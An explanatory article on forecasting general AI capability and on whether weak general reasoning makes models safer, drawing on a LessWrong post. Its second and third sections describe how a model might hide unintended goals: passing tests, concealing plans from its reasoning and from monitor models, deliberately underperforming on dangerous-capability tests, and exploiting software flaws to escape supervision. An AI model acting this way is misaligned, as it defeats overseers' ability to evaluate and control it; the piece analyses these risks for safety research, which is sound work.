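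Forecasters need to be careful when extending a trend line for general capability. Epoch AI set its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the 20 points between them are not a fixed quantity of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as a rise from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't show that ability is growing at a constant rate. Predictions about particular tasks are easier to check, such as whether a model will be able to diagnose faults in an unfamiliar machine for under $10.

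### Does weak general skill make models safer?

The LessWrong post argues that weak general reasoning is good for safety while it lasts. A model trying to hide goals that its developers didn't intend would have to behave well in tests, avoid revealing its plans in its written reasoning or internal activity, and get past other models that monitor it. It could hardly have practised that exact combination, so success might take strong general reasoning. It would also be hard for the model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it had to work out how without writing anything down. Egg Syntax similarly wrote in 2024 that a model that can't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators is unlikely to carry out a coup.

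This protection applies only to skills a model has not learned through training. Developers train models heavily in programming, and the strongest ones are already very good at exploiting software flaws, one of the skills a model would need to escape supervision. People could also misuse a model's specialized ability even if the model had no general skill. So weak general skill is more reassuring about elaborate deception than about harm in fields where models are already strong.

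The protection could also end suddenly. If current methods produce general skill slowly, companies have a strong reason to look for others that learn from less data. They could immediately use the computers and data they already have with a new method, a situation known as an overhang, and abilities might then jump. One reply to the post notes that Google DeepMind's approach to safety assumes no large, discontinuous jumps in general capabilities. Techniques that researchers tested on today's language models might not work on a very different system. The new system might also be easier to steal, because a short description of a better method is easier to copy than an enormous file of weights.

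A jump isn't inevitable. A new method could start out worse than the old one and improve over several years, which would give researchers time to study it. Developers might also gradually give existing models the ability to learn during use. But slow progress in general skill under current methods doesn't guarantee slow progress under the next one, so developers would need to repeat their safety tests whenever the training method changes substantially, even if ordinary benchmark scores have barely moved.
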